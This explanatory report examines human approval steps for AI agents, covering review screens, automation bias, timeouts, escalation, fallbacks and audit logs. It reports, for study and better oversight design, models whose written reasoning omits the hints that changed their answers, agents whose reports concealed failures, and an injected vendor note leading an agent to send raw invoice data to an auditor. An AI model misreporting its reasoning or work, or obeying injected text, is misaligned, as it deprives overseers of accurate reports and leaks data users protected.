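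Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets the developer attach a "hint", a message that explains what the reviewer has to decide. One sample asks a manager to approve or reject a request for time off, but its hint leaves out how many days the employee wants. The hint in another sample is better because it includes the amount of a reimbursement and the fact that it exceeds a 1,000-dollar limit, but it leaves out what the money was for. The feature, which Google still labels experimental, also lets the reviewer give a more detailed answer than yes or no. In the time-off sample, the manager can approve fewer days than the employee asked for.

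Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that maintains cloud systems, shows reviewers a fuller prompt. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory usage, proposes to restart it, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The prompt can be this specific because the product handles a narrow range of operations whose effects Microsoft knows in advance. The developer of a general-purpose tool can't know what a customer's function will do. *RM570434* (2026), a Microsoft product roadmap entry, describes an approval request for the agent-building tool Copilot Studio that would show the reviewer the agent's proposed action. Microsoft listed this feature as in development in September 2026.

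### Does the agent's reasoning help?

A reviewer who can see why the agent proposed a refund should be able to find the flaw in a bad proposal. But reading the explanation can also lead them to accept a proposal they would otherwise have questioned.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard Business School field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than people working alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often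 than those who saw only recommendations, but their choices were no better when compared with expert assessments of the entries.

Both groups with AI help chose better than people working alone, so following the AI was often right, but the explanations did not improve choices further. They made people more likely to follow the AI without helping them judge when it was wrong. This is a poor result for an approval step, where the reviewer is there to disagree with the agent when it is wrong. The screeners were working quickly through many entries, much like reviewers with a full queue.

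Other experiments found the same problem. The blog post *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites two experiments by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which explanations didn't reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published since 2015. They conclude that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This makes a good explanation for an approval card fairly hard to write.

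Explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Checking a proposed route through a hard maze is much quicker than finding one. In easier mazes, the explanation made little difference, presumably because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route.

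How easily a reviewer can check an explanation may account for much of the disagreement between the studies. A screener checking a paragraph on why an innovation lacks promise has to redo most of the evaluation. A reviewer can check "The product arrived damaged, according to a support ticket" in seconds if the card links to the ticket. Without the link, the reviewer has to search for the ticket, and a busy reviewer will often take the agent's word instead. A short list of claims, each linked to a record, is therefore likely to work better than AWS's full reasoning chain, though none of these experiments compared the two.

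Tools that make checking faster can also make reviewers overconfident. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record of its work more quickly. The display also made them more confident when they were wrong.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

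Reviewers who read an agent's reasoning carefully can still be misled, because a language model's account of how it reached an answer may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a particular option was correct. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

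Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test also used hints that were easy to follow without much reasoning, and a model may have to write out more of its actual reasoning when a task is too hard to do otherwise. But the concern extends to agents' accounts of their work in general. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions and on agents whose reports concealed failures.

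Suppose the refund agent approves exceptions mainly because every sample case in its instructions ended in approval. If asked for its reasoning, it might still cite the customer's gold status and the damaged product. Both facts could be true, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong, even though the agent would have approved the refund without either. The reviewer can still judge whether those facts justify the refund, but can't infer from the explanation that the agent would refuse a customer with neither gold status nor a damaged product.

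The agent's stated reasoning is somewhat useful because it gives the reviewer claims to check. If the agent writes that the policy allows returns within 60 days and the actual limit is 30, the reviewer can catch an error that would not have been visible from the proposed action alone. An explanation without errors is much weaker evidence that the proposal is right. Text from customers, emails and websites can also mislead the reviewer, either directly or through the agent's summary.

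### Showing what the action will cause

Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, a note from a vendor misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what the user originally asked for and what the file contains.

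Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that puts these facts together. It quotes the user's original instruction, names the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in plain words: the file contains raw invoice rows, and sending it would give them to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded steps that support it. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction. The facts come from a separate monitor that records each tool call and tracks which data each file came from, never from the agent's own description of its work.

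They tested this screen against three simpler ones. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen, each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, plus the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
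| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The function name and parameters that Bedrock returns resemble the second row. Adding the user's instruction and the log cut unsafe approvals by another 11 percentage points. The study added both at once, so we don't know which helped more. But neither of AWS's lists includes the original instruction, and a reviewer who hasn't seen "summary totals only" can't recognize a breach of it. A separate test of the monitor also suggests that the instruction matters. When Hossain and colleagues stopped the monitor from comparing actions with the user's policy, it caught 37.5% of the violations that only earlier steps could reveal, down from 86.2%.

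The evidence for arranging the facts around the consequence is weaker. Reviewers who saw the facts arranged this way approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 of 120 for those who saw the same facts in a log. Adjusted for task type and other differences, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Reviewers were also about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, so it would be worth trying even if it catches no more errors.

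The summary made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The summary also cannot reveal a violation that the monitor missed. In a test of the monitor itself, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. A confident summary that omits the violation could reassure the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries.

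The fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. The cost rule from the previous section gives a rough estimate of whether they are still worth using. Suppose again that 9% of proposed refunds are wrong, a reviewer's time costs 45 dollars an hour, and each wrongly refused customer costs 50 dollars in lost business. Moving from the simplest screen to the consequence screen raises the detection rate from 45% to about 76%, which saves an average of 9.71 dollars per review on a 350-dollar refund. The extra 17 seconds cost 0.21 dollars and the extra wrong refusals 2.65 dollars, leaving a gain of about 6.85 dollars per review. Under these assumptions, the consequence screen saves more than it costs on refunds above about 103 dollars.

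A real company should expect a smaller gain, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and people notice problems less often when problems are rare. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, too few to show how well the detailed screens work over a full working day. They rated both detailed screens as considerably more demanding than the simplest one.

Hossain and colleagues also had the monitor block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut the unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest having the monitor block clear violations and send people the cases it lacks the evidence to decide, stating on the screen what evidence is missing. The reviewer would then have a specific question to answer, such as where a file came from.

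### Judging the case before seeing the proposal

People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. This probably explains why the Greek teachers only partly corrected the wrong marks. One remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the AI's proposal. In the blog post on attention, behavioralengineer recommends this order and calls it the cheapest change in a review process they helped redesign. A team can try this with a collapsed panel or a checklist.

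Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about the nutrients in meals. In one, people decided before they saw the advice. In another, they had to wait for it, and in a third, they saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. People still accepted some wrong advice, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that introduced such a step should expect complaints, and perhaps reviewers who enter any answer to reach the next screen.

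Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the agent's proposal suits some actions better than others. A reviewer can read a customer's request, the order record and the returns policy, and decide whether to grant a refund without knowing what the agent proposed. With a shell command, the reviewer has little to judge until they see the command. They could still predict its effect before reading the agent's explanation, though no study here tested that approach. Judging first takes extra time, so it makes most sense for the highest risk tier.

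The order of the screens matters less if the agent has chosen all the evidence. A reviewer who sees only the documents the agent retrieved may independently reach the same wrong conclusion. The child welfare workers who corrected faulty risk scores could look up a family's records themselves. The equivalent for a refund reviewer is direct, read-only access to the order, the ticket and the payment history. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Direct access creates a privacy risk because reviewers can open customer records unrelated to the case, so a company would want to limit access to the records connected with each request.

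### Reviewing a whole plan

Another option is to show the reviewer the agent's plan before the work starts, instead of asking for approval at each step. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which a reviewer can't tell from a single request to send report.csv.

But an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the invoice example, the plan would have been to total the invoices and send the totals to the auditor, and any reviewer would have approved it. The agent started copying raw rows only after it read the vendor's note. Approving the plan would have prevented this only if the system had also checked the later steps against the plan and stopped when the contents of the file no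 longer matched what the user had approved.

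## What should happen when nobody answers in time?

If a reviewer is asleep, on holiday or busy with other requests, the agent may wait indefinitely unless the developer has set a timeout, after which it stops waiting. AWS lists the lack of a timeout as a mistake on both its security and its reliability page. The request can also disappear if the machine that holds it shuts down. Delays also tempt people to bypass approval, and AWS warns that this happens in emergencies when the approval process is heavy. Many users feel that constant waiting defeats the purpose of automation, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), an article about a new AWS service meant to reduce the waiting.

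### The AWS rule

AWS gives its most detailed advice for Step Functions, the service that pauses a workflow until an approval application returns a token. The steps are:

1. The developer sets a time limit on the step that waits for the reviewer.
2. If the limit passes without an answer, the step fails with a timeout error.
3. A "catch" rule in the workflow picks up the error and sends the case to an escalation step.
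4. The escalation step notifies a second reviewer or a manager.
5. If nobody responds, the system uses a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action.

AWS lists the second reviewer, the manager and the fallback as options and leaves the order to the customer. The fallback has to come last, and the escalation step needs its own time limit, because otherwise the escalated request can stall as the original did.

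AWS asks for a "defined time window" but doesn't suggest a length. The sample in AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* uses ten minutes, which is far too short for the 103-minute wait at Adventure Works.

That sample sets a "heartbeat" limit, which restarts whenever the approval application signals that the task is still active. If the application sends these signals automatically, it can keep a request open for months while nobody looks at it. An overall time limit on the step prevents this. AWS also notes that Step Functions generates a new token when a waiting task times out. The approval application therefore has to give the second reviewer a request with a valid token, and should tell the first reviewer that it's too late to answer.

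Other AWS tools leave more of this work to the developer. The customer's own application has to handle timeouts and escalation when it uses the confirmation and return-of-control features of Bedrock Agents. Background tasks in AgentCore usually wait for a Step Functions token, so Step Functions limits apply to them.

### Approving by default

AWS gives different advice about changes to the agent itself, such as a new prompt or tool. If a change waits several days for an unavailable approver, people may drop it or deploy it without approval. AWS therefore suggests automatically approving low-risk changes after a timeout and sending higher-risk ones to a backup approver.

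This advice fits poorly with AWS's own tiers for changes. The low-risk tier covers minor changes to prompt wording and logging, which need only automated tests. A company that followed the tiers would have no low-risk changes waiting for human review, so automatic approval would matter only at companies that had added a human check AWS doesn't ask for.

Automatic approval is also safer for these changes than it would be for an agent's actions. AWS wants every change to pass automated tests before a person sees it, and the system to restore the old version if quality falls. A refund issued by an agent has no equivalent test, and the company may not get the money back.

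An attacker could also exploit automatic approval by submitting a fraudulent refund request late on a Friday, or by flooding reviewers with harmless requests until the fraudulent one times out. If the system blocks unanswered requests, the same flood delays honest customers but doesn't pay the attacker.

### How long each platform can wait

Microsoft offers three possible remedies in its quiz question about approval requests lost when idle machines shut down. If a minimum number of machines were kept running, a crash or software update could still erase the requests. Shortening the approval window to 15 minutes would cause many more timeouts and still wouldn't protect a request if the machine shut down within that time. Only moving the requests to a durable workflow service, which stores them outside the machine's memory, deals with the cause.

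*Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) shows how a durable workflow operates on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An agent analyzes a fault in a company's systems at 2 a.m. and proposes a repair, and an engineer approves it at 9 a.m. The Durable Functions service saves the workflow's progress after each step, so the workflow uses no computing power while it waits. When the approval arrives, the service reruns the workflow's code from the beginning but uses the saved results for completed steps, so the code reaches the approval step almost at once and continues from there.

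With this method, the agent resumes with its analysis from 2 a.m. If the fault has changed by 9 a.m., the engineer may approve a repair for a problem that no longer exists. A developer can guard against this by adding a step that checks the system's current state after the approval. A refund needs the same check, because the customer may have received the money another way while the request was pending.

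In Sattiraju's sample, the workflow waits up to 72 hours for approval. If nobody answers by then, it ends with the status "expired", without carrying out the repair or notifying anyone else. The sample therefore has a timeout and a fallback but no escalation.

AWS has two services that can hold a request for up to a year. A Step Functions workflow waiting for a token will wait the full year unless the developer sets a shorter limit. The other service is durable functions for Lambda, which AWS (2025) announced on December 2, 2025. They work much like the Azure version, and AWS's *Lambda durable functions* explains that customers pay no computing charges during a wait. An ordinary Lambda function can run for only about 30 minutes, even after AWS doubled the limit in November 2026. The sample in Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* rejects a request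 if nobody decides within 24 hours.

AgentCore is less suitable for holding a request. AWS's *Handle asynchronous and long running agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes an agent that starts a background task, replies to the user immediately and lets the user check for results later. AgentCore by default ends a session after 15 idle minutes, so the agent's code has to report its status as busy while the task runs. A program that stops and waits for the reviewer can block these reports, causing AgentCore to end the session.

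Even a busy session can't run indefinitely. If the machine behind it is a microVM, a small temporary virtual machine, it can run for at most eight hours, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. With the newer Instances option, the limit is 14 days, IT Brief New Zealand reported in August 2026. A request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday and answered at 9 a.m. on Monday waits 64 hours, far longer than a microVM can run. AWS also advises against relying on session state for long-term storage, because AgentCore erases a session's memory when the session ends. It's safer to keep the pending request in Step Functions or a database and start a new session once the reviewer has answered. The new session also runs the current version of the agent's code, whereas an existing session keeps the version it started with.

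Microsoft's training module uses Power Automate, a tool for building workflows with little code. Its workflows time out after 30 days. For approvals that may take longer, Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate* recommends storing them in Dataverse, a Microsoft database, and using two workflows. One sends the request, and the other acts on the answer even if the first has timed out. Collab365, a trade publication, warns companies not to let the 30-day limit become their business deadline.

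Google's Workflows service can pause until an outside application sends a message to a callback address. *Governing agentic state*, a Google Cloud conference session about loan applications, describes a more elaborate design. It stores the state of a paused case in Firestore, a Google database, and runs the approval process separately from the agents to prevent timeouts. The developer still has to choose a deadline with this design, because a stored case can otherwise wait indefinitely for an answer.

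| Mechanism | Longest wait | What happens to the request at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Step Functions callback | 1 year | The workflow ends |
| Lambda durable function | 1 year | The function ends |
| AgentCore session on one microVM | 8 hours | It disappears unless the developer saved it elsewhere |
| AgentCore session on one Instance | 14 days | It disappears unless the developer saved it elsewhere |
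| Power Automate workflow | 30 days | The workflow ends, but a second one can act on an approval kept in Dataverse |

Most of these limits are much longer than any sensible deadline for a refund. Except in an AgentCore session, the reviewers' working hours and queue length will usually matter more than the technology.

### When reviewers fall behind

Requests can time out even when a reviewer is at work. Microsoft's list of monthly statistics for Adventure Works includes the share of reviews completed within four hours and the share escalated because of a timeout. Microsoft doesn't explain why it chose four hours.

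The simplest model in queueing theory has a single server, in this case one reviewer. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, then as long as λ is smaller than μ:

average time to a decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

share of requests that take longer than t hours = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

In both formulas, time runs from a request's arrival to the decision, including the review. Suppose a reviewer handles an average of 12 requests an hour. If 10 arrive per hour, the average time to a decision is 1 / (12 − 10), or half an hour, and only about one request in 3,000 takes more than four hours. If arrivals increase by 15%, to 11.5 per hour, the average time quadruples to two hours, and 13.5% of requests take more than four hours.

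| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Share over four hours | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | Almost none | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 0.03% | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 1.8% | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 13.5% | 23 |

At 12 or more requests per hour, the queue keeps growing, so it has no stable average. The last column shows why AWS recommends monitoring the number of queued requests. If open requests rise from 5 to 23, the company can see that its reviewer is close to the limit while most requests are still answered in time.

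The model makes several assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long.
- The reviewer takes requests in order and never stops work.
- No request leaves the queue before the reviewer decides it.
- The queue has been running long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

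Real approval queues depart from all of these assumptions to some extent. An agent that processes returns in a nightly batch sends many requests at once, which makes waits longer. A request that arrives just after the reviewer goes home will miss a four-hour limit even if the queue is empty. But at 11.5 requests an hour, a queue that starts empty needs more than a week of non-stop work to settle near an average wait of two hours. If the reviewer started every morning with an empty queue, waits would therefore be shorter than the formula predicts.

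A timeout removes requests from the queue, so the assumption that no request leaves early no longer holds. Suppose the system moves a request to a second reviewer if the first hasn't started it within four hours. At 11.5 requests an hour, the same kind of model then predicts that only about 0.6% of requests will time out, because each removal shortens the wait for every request behind it. The second reviewer would receive about one case every 14 hours. If the two reviewers instead shared a single queue from the start, the average time to a decision would fall from two hours to about six and a half minutes.

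Escalation can't solve a lasting overload. If 15 requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle 12, at least a fifth of them will time out, and most of the others will wait nearly four hours before the reviewer gets to them. Sending the excess to a manager who already has a full day's work only moves the backlog to the manager. The company has to hire more reviewers or revise its risk tiers so that fewer actions need review.

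### Evidence for blocking and escalation

The case for blocking unanswered requests goes back to "fail-safe defaults", a computer security principle that Saltzer and Schroeder argued for in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Mistakes in such a system tend to lock out people who should have access, and those people complain. When a system allows access by default, mistakes tend to let in people who shouldn't have it, and may go unnoticed.

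The same reasoning works fairly well for refunds. A customer whose refund is stuck will probably contact the company again, while one who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to mention it. But this is an argument about design, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not measure how often each kind of mistake happens. The argument also depends on the people affected noticing the refusal and knowing how to complain.

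Some evidence about escalation comes from hospitals, which send doctors electronic alerts that need a response. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh et al., 2009) examined 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans. Doctors and other clinicians left 18% of the alerts unacknowledged, and 92 patients (7.7%) did not get timely follow-up. The odds of a patient not getting timely follow-up were about twice as high when the alert went to two clinicians instead of one. Each may have assumed that the other would act, much like the pairs in Cymek's 2018 experiment.

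This is a reason to escalate a request to one named person at a time instead of notifying everyone at once. The system should also show who is now responsible, since two reviewers with the same open request could again leave it to each other. Singh and colleagues also found that the odds of a missed follow-up were much lower when the radiologist had spoken to the clinician as well, so a phone call may work better than another message for urgent requests. But the study was observational, and radiologists may have called about the findings that looked most serious.

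Acknowledging an alert made little difference. Patients did not get timely follow-up in 7.3% of the acknowledged cases and 9.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because clinicians acknowledged most alerts, about three-quarters of the missed follow-ups were in acknowledged cases, which an escalation rule for unacknowledged alerts would not have covered. This suggests that an approval system's timer should keep running until the reviewer decides, even after they open the request.

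None of this research tests the AWS rule directly. A doctor has to act on a scan result, whereas a reviewer may reject a proposed refund. The guidance from AWS, Microsoft and Google cites no experiment that compares deadlines, escalation paths or fallbacks for AI approvals. A company could run one fairly easily by randomly assigning low-value refund requests to a four-hour or an eight-hour limit, then comparing delays, complaints and mistaken refunds.

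### When blocking does harm

Blocking is a safe fallback only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to propose renewals of 600 dollars each, and 3 of every 100 proposals are wrong. If nobody reviews a batch of 100 and the system pays them all, the agency overpays 1,800 dollars, some of which it may recover. If the system blocks them all, 97 families go without a total of 58,200 dollars they are entitled to. Some of them may miss a rent payment before anyone looks at their case.

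A blocked renewal also has the same effect as a denial. Under AWS's scheme for benefits claims, a person decides every denial in supervised mode, but a timeout would stop the family's money without anyone deciding to stop it. If the agent had instead proposed ending the family's benefits, blocking the action would have kept the payments going. A rule to block all unanswered requests would therefore protect one family and harm another in the same circumstances, depending on what the agent proposed.

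Delay can do harm in technical work too. In Sattiraju's example, customers may have no service while the repair request waits, which could be three days under the sample's timer. Sattiraju also describes an agent that prepares a plan to lock down the system after a suspicious login. If the plan waits until morning, an intruder may have all night to copy data.

It's safer to choose the fallback by comparing what happens to people and systems under each option. These are possible fallbacks for some of the cases above:

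| Proposed action | Result of blocking it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Refund outside the returns policy | The customer waits | Keep the request open and tell the customer |
| Renewal of a family's benefits | Payments may stop | Continue payments for one month and review the case in that time |
| End of a family's benefits | Payments continue | Block |
| Repair of a failed service | The service stays down | Phone the engineer on duty, then a manager |
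| Lockdown after a suspicious login | An intruder may keep access | Suspend the one account until a person decides |

The fallbacks for the renewal and the login let the system act without approval, but only in a limited way that a person can later reverse. The company should set them in advance as fixed rules, so that the agent can't choose its own fallback. It should also restrict who can benefit from them. Continuing payments for a month to a family that has received benefits for years carries little risk, but new applicants could exploit the same rule by applying when they know the office is closed.

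For refunds, a rough calculation can show whether blocking an unanswered request is cheaper than paying it. At the same 9% error rate as before, the company can expect to lose an average of $31.50 by paying a $350 request. Blocking it costs nothing if the refund was wrong, but delays an honest customer in the other 91% of cases. Blocking is therefore cheaper if each delay costs the company less than about $35 (31.50 / 0.91).

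That cost depends on what blocking involves, which AWS doesn't specify. If the system closes the request and the customer has to start again, the company may lose the customer. In the previous examples, a wrongly refused customer cost 50 dollars in lost business, which would make blocking more expensive than paying. If the system keeps the request open and tells the customer when to expect an answer, the delay will probably cost much less than 35 dollars. Blocking is also the better choice if fraudsters learn that unanswered requests get paid, because far more than 9% of those requests would then be wrong.

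## What should be logged, and what can the log prove?

AWS and Microsoft recommend that the company keep an audit record of every request, whether it is approved, refused or times out. The record should include what the agent proposed, who decided, when, why and what happened next. An investigator can use it to reconstruct a single case, such as the refund that Adventure Works paid twice. Managers and auditors also combine many records to judge whether reviewers are doing their job. The recommended records are much better suited to reconstructing single cases than to judging reviewers.

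### What AWS and Microsoft record

AWS asks customers to log the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the action under review, the decision and the reasons for it, and any escalations. Customers have to collect this information from several places. Step Functions can log that a workflow paused and resumed, but the approval application has to log who decided and why. AgentCore's logs record what the agent did.

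AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends logging in named fields, including an identifier that links the entries for one task, because free text is hard to search. It warns against logging only errors, since an investigator then can't reconstruct the full sequence of events. For compliance records, it recommends storage in which nobody can alter an entry, though this doesn't ensure that the entry was accurate when the system wrote it.

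AWS also recommends removing personal data before logging. If that removes most of a customer's complaint, an investigator can't tell from the log what the reviewer read. The separately stored decision context would supply the missing text if the company kept it as long as the log and restricted access to it.

Microsoft's sample record of the 249.99-dollar refund has five parts:

- Identification: numbers for the decision, the session and the trace, the agent's name and version, and the time the record starts.
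- Input context: a summary of the request, the customer's status and history, the order value, the version of the returns policy and the data sources.
- Agent's recommendation: the proposed action, the raw and calibrated confidence, the reasoning, the business impact and the reason the case went to a person.
- Human review: a coded identifier for the reviewer, the decision, its time, a comment and a "review duration" of 103 minutes.
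- Execution outcome: the actions performed, their time and status, whether the system notified the customer, and the financial impact.

The version numbers let an investigator check the refund against the rules that applied in April, even if Adventure Works later changes its returns policy. The coded identifier hides the reviewer's name from most readers of the log but lets the company group decisions by reviewer.

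Other fields are less informative than they look. The status "success" means that the system carried out the actions, not that the refund was justified. The reviewer's comment cites the damage report and the customer's history, but the agent had already cited both, so the comment doesn't prove that the reviewer opened the support ticket. The sample also has no field for recording that a case passed from one reviewer to another, although Microsoft's monthly report is supposed to count escalations caused by timeouts.

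### How long to keep the records

Microsoft sets retention by class of decision:

| Class | What the company stores | Retention | Compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Standard logs | 30 days | None |
| Notable | Entry in the audit database | 1 year | Annual reporting |
| Auditable | Full audit trail | 3 years | Quarterly sampling |
| Regulated | Unalterable record | 7 years or more | Every case |

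AWS bases how long to keep a log on its purpose: 7–14 days for debugging, 30–90 days for operations and 1–7 years for compliance. Legal duties may require other periods.

The two approaches can conflict within one case. Microsoft's audit record links to a trace, which holds the detailed steps behind the decision. If the company treats the trace as an operational log and deletes it after 90 days, the link in a three-year audit record stops working. AWS also suggests keeping every trace for security-critical operations but only a sample for routine ones. Sampling saves money, but if a routine action turns out to have been wrong, its trace may not exist.

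### Google's audit logs

Google's audit logging is part of its general cloud infrastructure. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, its services' logs record who did what, where, and when. Customers can't switch off the log of administrative changes, such as a new configuration, but they have to switch on the "Data Access" logs. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* describes these as covering the use of model endpoints and operations that read or write user data. Customers also have to switch on logging for calls to Google's own tool servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. A company that never switched on these logs could find after an incident that it had a record of who configured the agent but not of which data the agent read.

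A developer can add application logs. The example entry in Google Cloud's *Set up logging* contains a time, a severity level, custom labels and a trace identifier. For an approval, the company would probably have to log the reviewer's name and reasons itself. If an approval application acts through its own account, an infrastructure log of who acted may identify only the application.

### Reading time and waiting time

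Microsoft's sample record starts at 14:32:18, and the reviewer approves at 16:15:42. The difference is 103 minutes and 24 seconds, so the "review duration" is the whole time from request to decision. The entry would be the same whether the reviewer spent 100 minutes or three seconds reading the case.

Microsoft accurately defines the review time field as the time from escalation to decision, and uses it to track a four-hour target. But its monthly report also uses the average to judge whether people review "quickly or thoroughly", which can't be determined from a number that includes waiting time. Under a heavy workload, the average would rise because requests were waiting longer, even if reviewers were reading less.

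A company can use AWS's notification time to separate some of the system's delay from the reviewer's delay. To separate waiting from reading, it also needs to log when the reviewer opened the case. The time between opening and decision is only an upper limit on reading time, because people leave windows open when they aren't reading.

Recording which evidence the reviewer opened may be more useful. In an experiment reported in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, most of them students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The researchers had planted errors that participants could find only by opening the applicants' individual pages. People who opened more of these pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.49, so page counts accounted for roughly an eighth to a quarter of the variation in performance. Page counts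 are therefore a useful warning sign but a poor basis for grading individual reviewers, who could also open pages without reading them.

Longer reviews aren't always better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that judged reviewers by time spent would have recorded the faster reviews as a decline in quality.

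### What a rejection rate can show

A rejection rate alone can't show whether reviewers read the proposals. Microsoft writes that rejection rates of 12–15% at Adventure Works confirm that oversight is genuine. Suppose two reviewers there each receive the same 1,000 proposals, of which 130 are wrong. One rejects exactly those 130. The other rejects 130 at random without reading any, so only about 13% of them, or 17, are wrong. Both reviewers have a rejection rate of 13%.

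| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 130 | About 17 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | About 113 |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | About 113 |
| Rejection rate | 13% | 13% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 13% |

Both reviewers meet Microsoft's standard. In general:

rejection rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. The log gives only the rejection rate, and many combinations of the other three produce the same result.

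Microsoft also treats approval rates above 95% across all agents as a warning that the agents are too conservative or the reviewers too lax. It doesn't mention that the agents may simply be good. If only 1% of proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and set off the warning. If 20% were wrong, a reviewer who caught half of them and refused 3% of the good ones would reject 12.4% of all proposals, which is within the range Microsoft considers genuine. That reviewer would still approve 100 wrong proposals in every 1,000 reviewed.

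A low rejection rate can prove that review is failing if the company has a separate estimate of how many proposals are wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the rejection rate divided by the share of proposals that are wrong. If a careful audit finds that 13% of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 3%, they catch at most 23% of the errors. Even a high rejection rate can't prove that review is working, because reviewers may be rejecting correct proposals.

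Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. If one reviewer rejects 26% of proposals and another with the same number of cases rejects none, the combined rate is 13%. Microsoft's monthly report is supposed to include each reviewer's approval rate, but the sample query groups results only by agent, even though it reads the reviewer's identifier. A developer who ran it unchanged would not see that one reviewer had approved everything. Comparing reviewers is fair only if they receive similar cases.

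The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was more careful in a 2019 blog post. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO said monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, rather than treat agreement alone as proof of failure.

### Removing an approval step because of its metrics

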